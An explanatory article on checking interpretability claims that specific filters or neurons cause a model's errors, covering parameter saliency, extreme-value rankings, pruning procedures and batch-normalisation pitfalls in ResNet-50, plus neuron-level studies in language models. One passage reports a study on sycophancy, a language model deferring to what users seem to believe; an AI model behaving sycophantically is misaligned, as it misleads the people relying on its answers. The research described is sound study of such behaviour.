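# Testing whether identified neurons or filters cause a model's errors, by pruning them and by fine-tuning them

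## What is claimed when filters are said to cause an error

Some interpretability methods, which explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, trace an image classifier's mistake to a small number of the network's parts. Researchers check such a diagnosis by switching those parts off to see whether the mistake goes away, or by retraining only those parts to see whether the answer comes out right. *Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) sets out both checks. Its main example is a photograph of a great white shark, with a seal and a boat also in view, that the classifier ResNet-50 labels "killer whale". Its method, parameter saliency, gives every filter in the network a score for that photograph. An analyst can then call the highest-ranked filters, say the top twenty, the cause of the error. ResNet-50 has 22,720 filters by the layer counts in *Understanding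 Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory* (Wang and Sato, 2023), so twenty is fewer than one in a thousand.

Levin and colleagues studied the shark photograph mostly through its pixels. They computed which parts of the picture drove up the scores of the ten highest-ranked filters, and the seal and the boat stood out. Covering the seal alone lowered the probability of "killer whale" but left the label wrong, while covering the whole highlighted area corrected it. When they pasted the seal and boat onto 40 other photographs of great white sharks, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them. This is decent evidence about which parts of the picture lead to the wrong label. Whether the twenty filters cause the error is a separate question, and the answer depends on what "cause" means.

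### The parts of an image classifier

ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network, a stack of layers that each take in arrays of numbers and output new ones. A convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights across its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. A filter is the set of weights that produces one grid of these sums, called the filter's feature map or output channel. A neuron is one unit of a layer, with a single output value per input or, in a language model, per token (a word or piece of a word). "Component" means any part that a method might identify, whether a filter, a neuron or something larger.

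The last layer gives each possible class a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into class confidences, which are positive and add up to one. The shark error means only that the confidence for "killer whale" is higher than the confidence for "great white shark".

Training reduces a number called the loss. For a classifier this is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the confidence in the true class, so a confident right answer has a loss near zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Parameter saliency starts from the size of these gradients. In the shark example, the scores of the ten filters fell by up to 80% as Levin and colleagues covered more of the highlighted area. They took this as confirmation that the highlighted pixels drive those scores, and it probably is. But gradients tend to shrink across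 the whole network as the confidence in the true class approaches one, so the scores of many filters that didn't contribute to the error would likely fall too.

Two features of the architecture affect what happens when someone switches a filter off. One is batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015) to speed up training. It rescales each value $x$ in a feature map:

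$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance (fixed after training), $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift. If all the weights of a ResNet filter are zero, $x$ is zero everywhere, but $y$ is $\beta - \gamma\mu/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$, which is usually nonzero, so zeroing the weights is not enough to silence the filter.

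The other feature is the residual connection, which adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Switching off a filter inside the block removes the filter's contribution, but the block's input still reaches later layers through the residual connection.

Pruning usually means removing weights from a network to make it smaller or faster. Here it means setting the chosen components to zero without retraining. This is the simplest kind of ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or another fixed or sampled value. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network, and here it changes only the chosen components.

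### Four meanings of "these filters matter"

The weakest claim is that the filters contribute to the wrong answer, meaning that their output on this photograph pushes the network towards "killer whale". A filter can do this even when it works correctly. If it detects a boat that is in the photograph, the error may come from how much weight later layers give to boats.

Someone who says that filters cause an error might instead mean that changing them can correct the answer, whether or not they contributed to the error. This is a claim about their leverage, which is how far a small change to their weights can move the model's answer.

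A toy model shows how contribution and leverage can differ. Let the preference for the wrong answer be $m = w_A h_A + w_B h_B$, where $h_A = 1$ and $h_B = 10$ are the signals reaching components A and B, and $w_A = 3$ and $w_B = 0.1$ are their weights. The model errs whenever $m$ is above zero, and here it is 4. Setting A to zero reduces $m$ by 3 and setting B to zero reduces it by 1, so A contributes three times as much. But lowering $w_A$ by 0.01 reduces $m$ by 0.01, while lowering $w_B$ by the same amount reduces it by 0.1, so B has ten times the leverage. A method that ranks components by contribution will therefore disagree with one that ranks them by leverage. *MODE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar distinction, warning that "an important feature may not have sensitive weights", though there importance means a feature's influence on a class over many inputs, not its contribution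 on a single input.

Calling a filter defective is a stronger claim. It means that the filter's weights are wrong and that restoring them would repair the error. Changing a filter that isn't defective can also offset an error that arises elsewhere, as a driver can offset a flat tyre by holding the steering wheel to one side. A defective filter may also contribute nothing to the output, because it fails to respond when it should. Restoring weights assumes that there is a right set to go back to, which is true of a network that somebody has deliberately damaged. For an ordinary ResNet-50, nobody knows what the right weights would have been, or whether the error belongs to a few filters at all.

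The last and strongest meaning is uniqueness: the named filters are the only place where the error can be found or fixed. Fixing the error through one set of filters doesn't establish this, because another set might work too, and ResNet-50 contains more than $10^{68}$ sets of twenty. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey of such work on language, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) note that finding groups of neurons by ablation would require trying every combination, and that the practical shortcuts are approximations that can miss some groups. Components also duplicate one another. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined neurons that predict a language model's factual errors and found that 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated strongly with others, so different ones could easily have been selected.

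Levin and colleagues shift between several of these meanings. They describe the filters to which the loss is most sensitive as "those which, when corrected, lead to the greatest reduction in loss", which is a claim about leverage. They also call the high-scoring filters "malfunctioning", which suggests defects, and they describe their framework as one for "finding the exact filters which are responsible for faulty predictions", which sounds much like a claim of uniqueness. Most writing on the subject is about this loose, which is a problem only when writers use evidence for one meaning to support another.

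### The two tests

In the pruning test, researchers set the named filters to zero without retraining the model, then record changes in the predicted label and in the model's confidence in the wrong and true classes. If this weakens or removes the error more than zeroing the same number of other filters does, they count the result as evidence that the named filters cause the error.

In the fine-tuning test, researchers update only the named filters, typically with one small step that reduces the loss on the misclassified image. They then check whether the network correctly classifies that image or others like it. Wang and Sato state the underlying assumption that if a method has found the right filters, updating them should improve performance.

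The assumption that a correct diagnosis leads to improvement is reasonable, but researchers testing a diagnosis must reason in the other direction, from an improvement to the conclusion that they had the right filters. That inference requires that updating the wrong filters would have helped less. This may not be true, because a small enough step down the gradient reduces the loss on that image for almost any set of weights. Pruning results don't establish that repairing a filter's weights would help, because pruning removes the filter's output instead. Of the four meanings, pruning bears most directly on contribution and fine-tuning on leverage. Either result needs further argument to establish a defect, and still more to establish uniqueness.

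### Where the tests came from

Ranking filters by their part in an error and then treating only the top-ranked ones is older than parameter saliency. Borkar and Karam (2017) did this in *DeepCorrect* for classifiers that fail on blurred or noisy pictures. They replaced one filter's output at a time on each distorted picture with its output on the clean copy, and ranked the filters by how much this raised accuracy. They then attached small trainable blocks to the outputs of the top-ranked filters and trained the blocks to undo the distortion, leaving the original filters unchanged. On blurred pictures from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, blocks on half the filters in six layers raised average accuracy from 25% to 60%, compared with 57% for fine-tuning the whole network. Borkar and Karam also trained blocks on randomly chosen filters for comparison.

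Borkar and Karam knew what each filter's output should have been for every distorted picture, information that later work mostly lacks. Their score therefore directly measures how much correcting a filter's output would help. It does not identify defective filters, since the same filters worked well on clean pictures and the problem was in the input. They also suspected that many of their top-ranked filters were highly correlated, so a smaller set might have worked as well.

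Ma and colleagues adapted a method from software engineering, where programmers find a bug by comparing the internal state of a failing run with that of a successful one. To find out which neurons in a network mattered for a class, they froze the network up to a chosen layer, trained a new output layer on top and read off its weights. They then subtracted the pattern for correct answers from the pattern for mistakes, and called the neurons that stood out "faulty". They thought it impossible to patch a network's weights the way a programmer patches a line of code, so instead of changing the faulty neurons directly, they used them to choose new training images. For a digit classifier that did badly on the digit 1, retraining with 500 chosen images and 1,500 random ones raised accuracy on that digit from 81% to 91%, while training on all the misclassified 1s lowered it to 77%. This shows that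 the diagnosis was useful for picking images, but it is much weaker evidence that the fault was in the named neurons, because retraining could alter weights anywhere in the model.

Levin and colleagues closed that gap by pruning and fine-tuning the named filters. They presented both interventions as checks on the ranking, writing that "we do not propose a new pruning or fine-tuning method". As checks, the interventions have to fail when the ranking is wrong, which a repair method doesn't have to do. Wang and Sato then used the same two tests to compare parameter saliency with a rival ranking of their own. In that comparison, the ranking whose filters yield the larger improvement looks like the better account of where errors come from.

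### The same claims about language models

In language models the named components are usually neurons, and several 2026 papers intervene on them directly. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to a fine-tuning test on sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to what the user seems to believe. They trained a simple classifier to detect sycophancy from the model's internal activity and used it to select about 3% of the neurons in certain layers. They described these neurons as "most responsible" for the behaviour and fine-tuned only those. In Google's small Gemma-2-2B model, the share of sycophantic choices fell from 91% to 50% on one set of questions but rose from 50% to 80% on political questions. A second classifier, trained on a different representation of the same activity, weighted the neurons very differently, yet fine-tuning its selection also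 reduced sycophantic choices on the first set to 50%. This fits the claim that changing the selected neurons can change the behaviour (leverage), but is hard to reconcile with the claim that only those neurons would do so (uniqueness). The baselines did not include fine-tuning an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

Switching neurons off has given mixed results. *H-Neurons* (2025) identified neurons that predict hallucination, but *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reported that zeroing such neurons changed almost nothing. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, had more success with Gemma 4 models that get stuck repeating themselves when asked for a long list. Small edits that set neurons to zero, amplified them or reversed their sign cut the loops from 46 to 12 in 384 trials, on prompts and random seeds not used to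 choose the edits. In the smallest model, though, ablating one layer at a time suggested that the repeated word took hold in layers 13 to 15, while the edit that worked best was in layers 10 and 12.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) gives the sharpest case so far. It studies mathematical solutions that go wrong at a single plus or minus sign, and in five models it traces the choice of sign mostly to the last quarter of the network. It then subtracts the direction that encodes the sign from each model's internal activity. In Llama-3.3-70B, this flipped 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in calculus problems. In Phi-4, where the location was just as clear, it flipped almost none, because about 15 layers were redundantly writing the same sign, and by a much wider margin.

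## How the filters to be tested are ranked

Both tests start with a list of filters ranked by their estimated responsibility for a mistake. For image classifiers, the ranking usually comes from parameter saliency, which Levin and colleagues compute from gradients separately for each misclassified image.

### From gradients to a score

The analyst runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the correct label, and finds the gradient $g_i$ of that loss with respect to each weight $i$. Parameter saliency keeps only the gradient's size, $|g_i|$. The image should come from outside the training set, because the gradients on training images are close to zero by the end of training.

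Next, the analyst averages these sizes within each filter. For a filter $k$ with $n_k$ weights, the average is

$$\bar s_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in k}|g_i|$$

Averaging compares filters by their effect per weight, so a large filter doesn't rank higher just because it has more weights. A filter in ResNet-50's first layer has 147 weights, while some in its last layers have 4,608. The average therefore understates the total effect of changing a large filter, since more weights can change at once.

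These averages are still not comparable between layers. In ResNet-50 they are larger in the early layers, and Levin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Early filters detect edges and textures, which occur in nearly every picture. Early layers also have fewer filters, so each matters more, and their effects accumulate through the network. Ranking filters by raw averages would therefore tend to put early ones first, whatever the picture.

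The last step therefore compares each filter with itself. The analyst computes $\bar s_k$ for every image in a validation set (images held out from training), takes the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and standardises:

$$\hat s_k=\frac{\bar s_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose filter 1's gradient has a mean of 0.010 and a deviation of 0.002, and its value on the misclassified image is 0.016. The filter's score is (0.016 − 0.010) / 0.002 = 3. Filter 2's gradient has a mean of 0.001, a deviation of 0.0002 and a value of 0.0018 on the same image, so its score is 4. Filter 2 ranks higher, although its gradient on that image is about a ninth as large.

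If a filter causes trouble on every image, its mean is also high, so standardising makes its score on any one image look ordinary. Levin and colleagues wanted this, since they were looking for filters that matter unusually much to a particular image. But it makes parameter saliency a poor detector of constant defects, unless the mean and deviation come from a network without the defect.

The method needs only gradients and a way to group weights, so it isn't limited to convolutional networks. Levin and colleagues tried it on the language model BERT by averaging over columns of weights, and Wang and Sato tried it on a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model.

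### The true label and the missing sign

The score depends on the true label, and it ignores whether each gradient is positive or negative. Both facts affect what the tests can show, and a short calculation helps to explain why. Suppose that the network divides nearly all its confidence between the true class and one wrong class, as it might between shark and whale. Write $z$ for a class's score before softmax, with $p$ again the confidence in the true class. Then

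$$g_i=(1-p)\,\frac{\partial\,(z_{\text{wrong}}-z_{\text{true}})}{\partial\theta_i}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the weight. The derivative on the right is the rate at which the wrong class's lead changes as the weight changes. A filter can therefore score highly because adjusting it would raise the shark's score, even if its present output does nothing for the whale. This is leverage, not contribution.

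A comparison by Levin and colleagues supports this reading. They nudged all the network's weights together, within a tight limit, to change the loss as much as possible, and then ranked filters by how far their weights had moved. Over 100 ImageNet images, 95% of the top 100 filters under parameter saliency were also in the top 100 under this ranking.

Every filter's gradient includes the same factor $(1-p)$, where $p$ is the network's confidence in the true class, so gradients shrink across the whole network as that confidence rises. The factor is 0.9 when the network is 10% confident of the right answer and 0.01 when it is 99% confident. Levin and colleagues observed that scores are higher on average for misclassified images, and took this as support for the idea that high-scoring filters are malfunctioning. But the loss function alone would produce much of that difference, whichever filters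 caused the errors.

Dropping the gradient's sign matters most for pruning. Setting a filter's weights to zero changes the loss by roughly $-\sum_i\theta_i g_i$, though this estimate is crude because zeroing a weight is not a small change. If two filters each have a single weight of 0.5, with gradients of 0.02 and −0.02, zeroing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.01 for the first filter and raises it by about 0.01 for the second. Both filters have the same average gradient size, so a high score doesn't predict whether removing a filter will raise or lower the loss.

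The missing sign may also explain why opposite mistakes can have similar scores. Levin and colleagues compared images by their full lists of scores. For a Great Pyrenees that the network had misclassified as a kuvasz, another large white dog, the closest matches included kuvaszes misclassified as Great Pyrenees. Correcting these two mistakes requires pushing the network in opposite directions, but swapping the classes in the formula changes only the sign of the derivative, which the scores leave out.

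### Ranking by rarity

Wang and Sato treat the ranking as a search for anomalies, in which a filter should rank high if its value on the misclassified image is one it rarely reaches. They prove that the standardised score ranks filters by rarity if every filter's values follow a normal distribution. (They print the inequality the wrong way round, since a higher score means a *smaller* probability of exceeding it.) The result holds even without normality, as long as all the filters' distributions have the same shape apart from their means and spreads.

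Even that weaker condition is doubtful. An average of gradient sizes can't be negative, and the network gets most validation images right, with small gradients. Each filter therefore probably has many low values and a long tail of high ones, with the length of the tail varying between filters. About 1 image in 740 scores above 3 under a normal distribution, compared with about 1 in 55 under an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail.

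Their replacement comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for questions such as how high a once-in-a-century flood would be. The peaks-over-threshold method sets a high threshold $T$, discards everything below it, and fits a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which the remaining values exceed $T$. A theorem guarantees that this curve fits the far tails of a wide range of distributions, so nobody has to assume a shape for the whole. If $n$ of the $N$ validation images exceed the threshold, the estimated probability that a value exceeds it by more than $x$ is

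$$P(X>T+x)\approx\frac{n}{N}\left(1+\frac{\beta x}{\alpha}\right)^{-1/\beta}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets the scale of the excesses, and $\beta$ sets how slowly the tail thins out. When $\beta$ is zero, the expression becomes $\frac{n}{N}e^{-x/\alpha}$. Wang and Sato set each filter's threshold at its 90th percentile, so $n/N$ is 0.1, and fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for every filter. Filters with the smallest probabilities rank first.

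This can reverse the order of the two filters in the earlier example. Suppose filter 1 has a thin tail, with $T=0.0125$, $\alpha=0.0008$ and $\beta=0$. Its value of 0.016 is 0.0035 over the threshold, so the probability is $0.1\times e^{-4.375}$, or about 1 in 800. Suppose filter 2 has a longer tail, with $T=0.0012$, $\alpha=0.0001$ and $\beta=0.25$. Its value of 0.0018 is 0.0006 over the threshold, so the probability is $0.1\times 2.5^{-4}$, or about 1 in 390. Filter 1 has the lower standardised score but the rarer value, so it now ranks first.

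The new ranking measures rarity better, but it starts from the same filter averages, so it still uses the true label and ignores the sign. It also assumes that filters behave unusually on the images they cause the network to misclassify. That is plausible, but an odd photograph can produce unusual gradients in filters that are working properly, and a filter that is behaving as usual can still cause an error.

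### Which layers the top-ranked filters come from

The choice of score greatly affects which parts of the network are suspected of causing errors. ResNets have five groups of convolutional layers, from conv1 at the input to conv5_x at the end. Wang and Sato counted how many top-ranked filters came from each group, using the top 25 filters of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and the top 20 of a smaller ResNet-18, which they had trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and then applied to SVHN (photographed house numbers). The table gives their results as percentages, beside each group's share of all the filters, calculated from the layer counts.

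| Group | ResNet-18: all filters | Parameter saliency | Peaks over threshold | ResNet-50: all filters | Parameter saliency | Peaks over threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 1.6 | 0 | 7.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.2 |
| conv2_x | 6.6 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 24.8 |
| conv3_x | 13.1 | 1.0 | 19.8 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| conv4_x | 26.2 | 2.5 | 31.0 | 40.6 | 24.2 | 15.1 |
| conv5_x | 52.5 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 40.6 | 73.6 | 50.8 |

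In ResNet-18, 96.0% of the top-ranked filters were in the last group under parameter saliency, compared with 40.0% under peaks over threshold. In ResNet-50, the figures were 73.6% and 50.8%. Wang and Sato conclude that parameter saliency is biased towards late layers and that their peaks-over-threshold version is less biased.

The group holds about half of ResNet-18's filters and two-fifths of ResNet-50's, so a random choice would also draw heavily on it. In both networks, parameter saliency picks from it about 1.8 times as often as chance would. Peaks over threshold is closer to chance for this group, but it over-selects filters near the start of the network. In ResNet-50, the first layer has 0.3% of the filters but supplies 7.2% of the top-ranked ones. For the choices to match the filter counts across all five groups of ResNet-50, 33% of the filters chosen by parameter saliency would have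 to come from a different group, compared with 37% of those chosen by peaks over threshold. In ResNet-18, the figures are 44% and 17%. Peaks over threshold therefore spreads its choices much more evenly than parameter saliency in the digit experiment, but on ImageNet the two are about equally uneven, though they over-select different layers.

An uneven spread across layers may be correct, because nobody knows which layers these networks' errors come from. Wang and Sato have a reasonable argument against it for the digits. A network trained only on white handwriting on a black background never learned to deal with colour, printed fonts and street backgrounds, so one would expect problems throughout the network, and a list with 96% of its filters from the last group looks suspicious. There is no such argument for ImageNet, where late layers may well be the right place to intervene. Wang and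 Sato got better results there by fine-tuning high-gradient filters from the last group alone than by following either ranking.

The smaller standard deviations in late layers can't fully explain the bias, although Wang and Sato think it arises from dividing by them. A small deviation doesn't raise a filter's score if the filter's mean and value are small in proportion. If every gradient of filter 2 in the example were multiplied by ten, its mean, deviation and value would all grow tenfold, but its score would still be 4.

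The shape of the distribution is a more likely cause. Suppose a filter's average gradient is 1 on one image in a hundred and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.01 and its standard deviation is about 0.1, so it scores about 10 whenever it is involved. A filter with normally distributed values would almost never score that high. Filters in late layers may be more like the first kind, since they tend to respond to particular objects rather than to edges and textures in general. *Model Doctor* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence for this. It reports that each class depends on only a few filters in a network's last layers, and that the number of such filters falls with depth. If this is right, peaks over threshold addresses the actual problem, because it would treat the example filter's value of 1 as a 1-in-100 event rather than an extremely unlikely one.

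The skew toward late filters complicates any comparison with randomly chosen filters. About 18 of the 25 filters that parameter saliency picks in ResNet-50 come from the last group, compared with about 10 of 25 random ones. The top-ranked set may therefore do better in a test just because late filters do better in general.

### Other ways to name components

Pruning and fine-tuning tests need only a list of components, which doesn't have to come from gradients of the loss, and researchers have produced such lists in many other ways. *Model Doctor*, by Feng and colleagues, measures how strongly a class's score responds to changes in a filter's output, whereas parameter saliency looks at the filter's weights. It adds up the absolute derivatives over the whole feature map and averages them over about 100 images of the class. This shows which filters normally matter for a class such as cats,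 and an analyst can compare them with the filters that mattered in a failure. The method then retrains the network with a penalty on unusual dependencies. This raised accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points for 16 classifiers on a reduced version of ImageNet, and usually by less on other datasets. As with Ma and colleagues' retraining, any weight could change, so the gains are not a fine-tuning test of the diagnosis.

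A ranking can also keep the sign of each effect, which makes it more directly useful than an unsigned score for deciding what to switch off. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that removes the connections leaving one node (a neuron or channel) at a time and records how the score of a chosen class changes over many images. Working backwards from the output, the method builds a graph of the nodes with statistically significant effects. It labels nodes necessary if removing them lowers the class's score, and noisy if removing them raises it. In four ImageNet classifiers, masking fewer than 20% of the necessary nodes sharply reduced accuracy on the class, while masking noisy ones could correct errors.

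A common approach in language models is to look for neurons associated with a particular output. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) studied why models write the digit 1 too often in arithmetic. They converted each neuron's output into a ranking of the model's vocabulary, scored the neuron by how far it favoured "1" over the other digits, and pruned the top 0.01%. On root-finding problems, the share of 1s in the answers of Mistral-7B, a small open model, fell from 21.6% to 10.7%, but its accuracy also fell, from 0.93% to 0.85%. The ranking found neurons that promote the digit, which are not necessarily the neurons that cause wrong answers. Candidate neurons can also come from sparse probes, the simple classifiers used to pick out hallucination neurons, or from software repair methods. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025) describes repair methods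 that locate faulty neurons by causal analysis, perturbation or probing and then search for better weights.

The tests apply to all of these rankings, but passing a test is less informative when the ranking uses the same intervention. Ahmad and colleagues choose nodes by the effect of removing them, then check the choice by masking those nodes, though on different images. Parameter saliency overlaps with fine-tuning in a similar way, because both use the gradient of the same loss.

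The overlap is greatest in *RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trains a set of on-off switches directly. Each switch controls one row of weights in a language model, and the training searches for a small set of rows whose removal corrects wrong answers without spoiling right ones. Qwen3-8B, an open model, nearly always got five types of arithmetic word problem wrong. Switching off fewer than 0.5% of the eligible rows raised its accuracy on them from between 0% and 4% to between 76% and 94%, but those figures include the problems used in the search. Switching off the same rows raised accuracy on reworded versions of the problems by only 15 percentage points on average. The reworded problems are the fairer test of whether the rows are related to the type of mistake, and on that evidence they are, but much less than the first figures suggest.

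## The pruning test, step by step

The pruning test switches off filters from the top of the ranking for one misclassified image downward, to see what happens to the mistake. Levin and colleagues liken it to a common check on explanations that highlight pixels, in which researchers delete those pixels and see whether the prediction changes. Switching off a filter is less simple than deleting a pixel, and it takes more care than the published descriptions suggest.

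### The procedure

An analyst with a trained network, a misclassified image and its true label would proceed as follows:

1. Run the image through the intact network. Record the confidence in the wrong class (the one the network predicts) and in the true class.
2. Rank all the filters for that image.
3. Set the top-ranked filter to zero, run the image again, and record both confidences and the new label.
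4. Zero the second filter as well, then the third, and so on up to a limit such as 100, recording the same three things each time.
5. Restore the network and repeat steps 3 and 4 with randomly chosen filters, then again with filters from the bottom of the ranking.
6. Restore the network and move on to the next image, which gets its own ranking.

The ranking comes from the intact network and is not updated during pruning, although removing the first filter changes the gradients of those that remain. The filter ranked twentieth might therefore rank differently if the ranking were recomputed after the first nineteen were removed.

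The test is slow because each image needs its own pruned copies of the network. With 10,000 images, 100 counts and three sets of filters, the analyst has to run the network 3 million times. Testing only every fifth count would cut this to 600,000.

The three measurements can disagree, so the analyst needs all of them. Here are some invented figures for the shark photograph:

| Filters zeroed | Killer whale (wrong) | Great white shark (true) | Grey whale | Label |
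|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | killer whale |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.10 | killer whale |
| 30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.16 | great white shark |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.31 | grey whale |

After 10 filters are pruned, confidence in the wrong class, "killer whale", has fallen by a quarter, but the predicted label is still wrong. After 30, the label is correct, mainly because confidence in "killer whale" has dropped sharply, while confidence in the true class, "great white shark", has risen by only 0.05. After 100, confidence in "killer whale" is at its lowest, but the network now predicts a different wrong class and is less confident in "great white shark" than it was before pruning.

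A fall in wrong-class confidence is the weakest of the three signs, because almost any serious damage to a network will stop it favouring the class it used to predict. A rise in true-class confidence is less likely to happen by accident. A corrected label is what people care about in practice, but it is a crude measure. A tiny change can flip the label of an image whose top two classes are nearly tied, while a large improvement on another image can leave its label unchanged.

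### Switching a filter off

Setting a filter's weights to zero isn't enough to remove its effect, because batch normalisation turns the zeros into a constant, $\beta-\gamma\mu/\sigma$ (leaving out the tiny $\varepsilon$). *Operation-Aware Soft Channel Pruning using Differentiable Masks* (2020) explains that the stored mean and variance used to compute this constant come from the small batches of images used in training. Both research teams took their ResNet-50 from PyTorch, a software library that uses the stored values whenever a network is in evaluation mode.

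Suppose that the learned scale $\gamma$ is 1, the learned shift $\beta$ is 0.2, the stored mean is −0.5 and the stored variance is 0.25. The square root of the variance is 0.5, so the output is 0.2 + 0.5/0.5 = 1.2. The result depends on what else the analyst sets to zero:

| Set to zero | Output after batch normalisation |
|---|---|
| Weights only | 1.2 |
| Weights and shift | 1.0 |
| Weights and scale | 0.2 |
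| Weights, scale and shift | 0 |

Only the change in the last row switches the filter off. In the intact network, this filter's normalised output has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, because normalisation gives each channel a mean of $\beta$ and a standard deviation of $\gamma$. Zeroing the weights alone therefore leaves the filter on, with its output fixed one standard deviation above its usual mean at every position in every picture.

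The third row corresponds to a method for shrinking networks in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018). The method drives scales to zero during training, then absorbs the constants left behind into the next layer so that deleting the channels changes almost nothing. A constant map stays constant after the next convolution, except near the edges of the picture, so the leftover value acts much like a change to the next layer's bias (a fixed number added to a layer's output) and can move the class confidences on its own. A pruning test that leaves such a constant in place therefore both removes the filter's response to the picture and shifts the input to later layers.

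### What the two papers describe

Levin and colleagues write that they zero the filter's weights and the biases of the associated batch-normalisation layer, and that the input to the next convolutional layer is then "always zero". This procedure is the second row of the table, where the output is 1.0. The input would be zero if batch normalisation used the mean of the current batch, because a map of zeros has a mean of zero and only the shift, which they also zero, would be left. But then the prediction for one image would depend on the other images in the batch. They say that they used the stored statistics in their fine-tuning experiments, but don't say which statistics they used for pruning.

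The procedure sometimes still works if the next function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the stored mean in the example were 0.5 instead of −0.5, zeroing the weights and shift would leave −1.0, which ReLU would turn into zero. So the description is right for only some filters, depending on the signs of the stored mean and the scale.

It also depends on where in a block the filter is. Each block of ResNet-50 has three convolutions. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* applies ReLU after each of the first two, but after the third it adds the block's input (the residual connection) before applying ReLU. The third convolution has four times as many filters as either of the others, so it accounts for about two-thirds of the network's filters. Even if the analyst silences one of these filters perfectly, the next layer's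 input from that channel usually isn't zero, because the block's input is still added.

This is consistent with the test's aim, which is to remove one filter's contribution, because the values arriving through the residual connection come from elsewhere. But a leftover constant does more harm here. Suppose the block's input to a channel is 0.8 and the filter adds 0.5, making 1.3. Silencing the filter should leave 0.8. If zeroing the weights and shift leaves a constant of 1.0, the total is 1.8, so the channel's value rises by 0.5 when it should fall by 0.5.

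Wang and Sato write that they set all the values in the filter to zero, and they don't mention the batch-normalisation parameters. They reason that the filter can no longer affect the classification because its convolution outputs only zeros. They are right about the convolution, but the normalisation after it would still output 1.2 in the example.

Such differences are common in work on pruning. *Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022) treats zeroing the biases as enough to make a channel's output zero, but then assumes that pruning a channel sets all its normalisation parameters to zero, which does make the output zero. *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2019) studies the effect of temporarily zeroing filters during training. One of its experiments leaves the normalisation parameters alone, and a variation zeroes the scale and shift too. Methods that physically shrink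 a network don't have this problem. *ResRep* (2020), for example, discards a channel's normalisation entries along with its filter.

The safest approach is to multiply the filter's normalised output by zero before the residual connection adds anything to it, which has the same effect as zeroing the weights, scale and shift. In a network without batch normalisation, a convolution may have its own bias that also needs zeroing. Analysts can run a few different images to check that the filter's contribution is zero for all of them. Neurons in language models are easier to prune, because researchers can usually set a neuron's output to zero directly.

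It is hard to say how much the leftover constants affect the published results. Anyone could calculate each filter's constant from the means and variances stored with the trained network. Randomly chosen filters leave constants too, so comparing against them reduces the problem, but only to the extent that the constants are about as large in both sets.

### Results on ImageNet

Levin and colleagues ran the test on every image in the ImageNet validation set that ResNet-50 misclassified, more than 10,000 images. They switched off up to 100 filters per image, averaged the results for each number of filters, and calculated 95% confidence intervals by resampling. They compared the top-ranked filters with random ones and with the lowest-ranked.

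| Measure | Top-ranked filters | Random filters | Lowest-ranked filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-class confidence | falls by up to 30% at 100 filters | falls by about 7% | no effect |
| True-class confidence | highest near 20 filters, then declines | rises much more slowly | no significant effect |
| Labels corrected | 12% near 30 filters, then declines | rises more slowly | some, but far fewer than random |

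The wrong-class result is the clearest. Switching off the top-ranked filters weakens the mistaken answer about four times as much as switching off the same number of random ones. With so many images, chance is not a plausible explanation. On average, the top-ranked filters for an image matter much more than others to the network's answer on that image.

The evidence that removing them improves the answer is much weaker. The graph of true-class confidence runs only from −2% to 1.5%, so the average gain is at most about 1.5%, while confidence in the wrong class falls by up to 30%. Whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original confidence, on average most of the confidence taken from the wrong class goes to other wrong classes.

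At the best count, pruning corrects 12% of the images, which is more than 1,200, but the model still misclassifies the other 88% or so. Many of the corrections probably happened as in the invented shark example, where the wrong class fell below a true class that had hardly moved. The true class may have risen a lot on some of the 1,200 images, though, because an average can hide large gains on a few.

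True-class confidence and the correction rate both fall after the first 20 or 30 filters are pruned, while wrong-class confidence keeps falling throughout. Levin and colleagues expected this, because pruning destroys filters instead of correcting them, and some of those filters are needed to recognise the true class. Choosing the number of filters by wrong-class confidence alone would therefore mean pruning 100, which leaves the network worse at finding the right answer than pruning 20. The advantage over random filters in corrected labels also shrinks at high counts, because the correction rate for the identified filters is falling while the rate for random filters is still rising.

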